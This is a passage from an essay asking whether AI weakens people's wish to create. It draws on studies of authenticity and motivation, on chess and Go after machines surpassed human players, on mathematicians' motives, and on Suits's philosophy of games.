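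People felt less authentic the more of the work AI did, as expected if AI itself caused the loss of authenticity. But the correlation was only −0.13, so AI's share of the work accounted for less than 2% of the variation in authenticity. Carson and colleagues infer that almost any use of AI weakens the feeling. But the same pattern would appear if people mostly used AI for things they cared less about.

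The researchers asked people about works they recalled making because they doubted that people would feel much love for something they made in a laboratory. This is reasonable, but it makes cause and effect hard to separate. In the third study, they tried to change how much love people saw in their unaided work by having them think about the parts they had or had not felt passionate about, but this made no clear difference. The idea that AI-assisted work feels less authentic because it contains less love therefore rests on a correlation.

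Even if AI makes creating less satisfying, people will not necessarily create less. Someone who gets less pleasure from making pictures with AI has a good reason to keep drawing by hand, as Morris expected people to choose handiwork for pleasure. People whose employers want them to use AI have less choice. Penn State describes a study of about 270 professionals in which copying and pasting AI's answers could make people doubt their skills and find their work meaningless. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* similarly warns that people who are passive in the early creative stages can become less satisfied and do worse work, and that stronger writers may be affected more.

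### Going back to working alone

Using AI for one task may also make the next one less appealing. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments in which Wu and colleagues tested this with 3,500 participants. Some people used ChatGPT for a first task, such as writing a Facebook post or a performance review, and then did a second task without it. Others did both tasks without ChatGPT. People who had used ChatGPT reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom when they went back to working unaided.

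Carson and colleagues, who cite the experiments, say that motivation fell further and boredom rose more among people who had used AI than among those who worked alone throughout. That comparison matters because anyone might tire of a second writing task. Wu and colleagues think people who didn't feel fully in charge of the result became disconnected from the work. A simpler explanation is that writing an email by hand probably seems duller just after a machine has written one.

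The researchers chose the tasks, which included writing performance reviews, something few people do for pleasure. A poet who has ChatGPT write her emails may find the next email tedious without losing interest in poetry. The result is more worrying for a poet who has it start her poems, because she may then find it boring to start one herself. The result also fits the earlier finding that people gave up on problems more readily after losing access to AI. But neither finding shows how long the boredom lasts.

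### Seeing what AI makes

People also see a lot of AI work they had no part in making, and this may encourage them to create. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) showed two groups the same jokes, drawings, poems and stories. They told one group that AI had made the work and the other that another survey participant had. Those who thought it came from AI were more confident that they could do better.

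| Work shown | Confidence if credited to AI, from 1 to 7 | Confidence if credited to a person |
|---|---|---|
| A joke | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| A pencil drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| A poem by Robert Frost | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| A short story | 5.00 | 3.90 |

In the story experiment, the researchers also asked people whether they would like to write a story themselves afterwards. Of those who thought they had read an AI story, 23.5% said yes, compared with 14.5% of the others, a difference of roughly 18 people, with about 200 in each group. Participants were paid per survey and had a reason to finish quickly, so even a small increase is encouraging. But those who said yes did not have to write anything.

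The extra confidence did not make people funnier. In another experiment, everyone wrote a caption for a cartoon. Those who had seen a caption credited to AI rated their own captions as funnier, but three judges who did not know each writer's group found no difference. For amateurs this hardly matters, because writing a bad caption is still creative activity.

All these experiments compared work credited to AI with work credited to another person, so seeing another person's work may lower confidence, and AI's work may not raise it at all. Reich and Teeny attribute the difference to people's low opinion of AI's creativity. When they showed people a factual paragraph instead of a story, confidence was the same whether the paragraph was credited to AI or to a person. When they described an AI as having more emotional depth, people became less confident in themselves.

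The evidence that looking at AI's work boosts people's confidence was collected between June 2024 and February 2025. AI has since become better at creative writing, and lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's comparison preferred its prose to that of trained writers. The boost may shrink as more people notice this. The evidence also covers only looking at AI's work, not using AI. In a study reported by PsyPost, people felt less creative when using AI, although those with more practice were more confident in their ability to create with it.

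### Chess after the machines won

Chess is a good test of whether people keep up a difficult skill after machines surpass them. It takes years of practice to play well, and players have had to get used to better machines since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Playing chess is not quite creative activity in the sense used here, though, because most players want to win rather than make something.

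People have kept playing chess in enormous numbers. According to *Chess Stats*, Chess.com had one million members in 2010 and ten million in 2014. By March 2026 it had 252 million, the company reports in *The Board Report* (2026). Some of these accounts must be abandoned or duplicates, but an average of 9.7 million people used the site each day that quarter, almost 18% more than a year earlier. *State of Chess* counts 23 million games on 17 February 2026 alone, excluding games against computers.

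Most of this growth had causes other than better machines. Online play made it easy to find an opponent, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many beginners in 2020. The figures still show that many people will practise something a phone can do far better. Spectators have stayed too. Kasparov said that AI had not hurt chess and that people were still interested in human players, according to The Decoder.

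Chess tournaments ban help from computers, so players don't lose titles or prize money to machines. Most artists have no such protection. An illustrator has to compete for clients with people who use image generators, and often with clients who generate images themselves.

### Go and the players who felt diminished

Go is a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. It was popular among people who liked to think machines would never master it. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

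AI is probably not the main reason Go looks much weaker than chess in Japan. In the Japan Productivity Center's survey, 1.0% of respondents (about 33 people) had played Go in 2025, while 4.2% had played shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which programs also beat the top players. Go was also losing players long before AlphaGo. *Sharp rise in go popularity in Japan* (2010), a forum post about earlier editions of the same report, gives 5.6 million players in 1994 and 2.5 million in 2008. The counting method then changed, so later totals are hard to compare. Japan Press Weekly's *JCP committed to popularizing and developing ‘go’ and ‘shogi’* (2024) puts the number of players at about 1.3 million.

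The professional Go players who remained got better. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves from the openings of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It used a Go program, KataGo, to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the best move available. The quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

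They measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that departed from every earlier game in their records. If the first nine moves had occurred in that order before but the tenth had not, the tenth was the new move. The earlier the new move came, the more novel the game. New moves naturally came later as the records grew, but after AlphaGo, players began making them sooner.

Their new moves were also better than before. Until 2016, new moves scored an average of 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the researchers' quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was only 0.09 points.

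Shin and colleagues found several signs that players were doing more than memorising the program's moves. Moves that differed from KataGo's first choice improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players also replied better when an opponent made a move the program would not have chosen, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

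The study has no comparison group, so it cannot rule out other changes around 2016 as causes. It also measures novelty against past games rather than variety among current players. If every professional learns the same new opening from the same program, their games are novel at first and then start to look alike. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train by replicating AI's moves instead of developing their own style, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because professionals matched KataGo's choice about 40% of the time in the opening moves that Shin and colleagues studied, mostly in games played before AlphaGo existed.

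Better play did not console Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019. He later explained, "I could no longer enjoy the game" (The Star, *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, 2024). He also said that losing to AI had in a sense meant his "entire world was collapsing" (The Decoder, *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*). He told MIT Technology Review, "I learned Go as an art," in an interview quoted in the forum post *Article* (towforce, 2026). He thought copying moves from an answer key was no longer art.

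For Lee, the three reasons for creating depended on one another. He was among the best, he saw his style as an expression of his personality, and he enjoyed playing. When he lost the first, he lost the other two. His older brother Lee Sang Hoon, a professional player, was also shocked by the result, but he kept playing and now trains with AI. Lee has since become more hopeful about AI's uses. At an AI company's event in March 2026, he said that AI could make Go easier to learn, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*.

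Few people play Go to be the best, as Lee did. A beginner at a club already knows that thousands of people play better than she does, so it makes no difference to her that an AI does too. AI's threat to the wish to be the best therefore affects only a small number of people, but they include many of those who do the most original work.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

Mathematicians care more than most people about being first, because journals rarely publish a theorem that someone else has already proved. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the English mathematician G. H. Hardy named three main motives for research: curiosity, professional pride and ambition. AI that proves new theorems can satisfy the curiosity of someone who only wants to know whether a statement is true. It makes ambition harder to satisfy, since a person who spends three years on a problem may find that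 a machine has solved it in an afternoon.

A human competitor has had a similar effect. In the 1970s the American mathematician William Thurston quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers like the pages of a book. He recalled in his essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that other people soon left the subject, and that some were advising students not to enter it because he was clearing out the problems.

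Thurston thought they were wrong to leave, since many interesting questions remained. He partly blamed himself, because his papers were hard for newcomers to follow and he had supplied theorems when people also wanted to understand the subject for themselves. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his ideas and left more for others to do.

Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that a flood of AI proofs could drive people out of a subject even if many problems remained open. AI may be better than Thurston was at explaining its work, since it can answer a student's questions at any hour. But the mathematicians who gave up foliations could move to subjects that didn't interest Thurston, while AI works in all of those subjects too.

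Thurston's own account of the purpose of mathematics is more reassuring. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking far more cases than a person could. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought few of them doubted the result, and that their unhappiness reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding". A machine cannot satisfy that desire just by finding a proof, because people have to understand it for themselves. But reading and explaining proofs is different work from discovering them, and people who became mathematicians to make discoveries may not want to do it.

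### Creating as a game

Some philosophers argue that an activity can still be worth doing when nobody needs what it produces. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule against this because without the rule she could not play golf.

Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything people could want, including the answers to every scientific question. People there could still build houses because they enjoy carpentry, or investigate a question without looking up the answer, as people do crosswords without turning to the solution. Suits argued that these activities would now be games. He concluded that games would be the only thing left to do in such a world and were therefore the ideal of existence.

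In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher worried that as machines solve more of the world's problems, people will have less effect on the world and may become passive. But he thought games could still offer a good way to live, because players can master a craft, make friends and achieve something difficult. Millions of people play on Chess.com even though computers play better, which gives this view some support. By the same reasoning, someone can still write a sonnet for the challenge of the form, even if a chatbot can write one too.

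Suits himself thought that many people in his utopia would find life pointless if they believed they were only playing. They would persuade themselves that hand-built houses were better than the machines', and that scientists needed to solve old problems again. In the end they would ban the machines. Lee's complaint about Go is similar, since he had wanted it to be more than a game.

### Whether art and research are more than play

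Research usually has a purpose beyond the research itself. A chemist looking for a cancer drug wants patients to live. If AI has already found the drug, she may enjoy searching for it as much as before, but most people would think the search had lost most of its point. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argued in "Games and the Good" (2006) that doing something difficult has value even in a game, but has more when the goal is also worth reaching. On this view, a scientist who can only repeat a machine's discoveries has lost the added value of pursuing a worthwhile goal, and games can't replace it.

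Art is a harder case because its purpose sometimes depends on who makes it. If a man wants a polished wedding toast, a chatbot can supply one, and writing it himself is an unnecessary obstacle. But if he wants to tell the couple what their friendship has meant to him, a chatbot's toast is no substitute, because he has to work out what he thinks. Writing the toast is then not a game by Suits's definition, since the obstacle is part of reaching the goal.

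Suits also thought his utopia would have no art, because art is about hopes, fears and losses that nobody there would have. AI that does creative work does not remove those hopes, fears and losses. People still have deaths to mourn, for example, so they have the same reasons to write elegies even if a machine can write them too.

This protects self-expression better than it protects the audience for it. The guests at a wedding know the speaker and want to hear from him. A stranger listening to a song may not care who wrote it, and many of Deezer's listeners evidently do not know that some tracks in their playlists are AI-generated. Audiences are also harder to find than chess opponents. A website can pair each player with someone else who wants a game, but it cannot find a reader for every novel, because a novel takes hours to read and the other people on the site may be busy writing their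 own.
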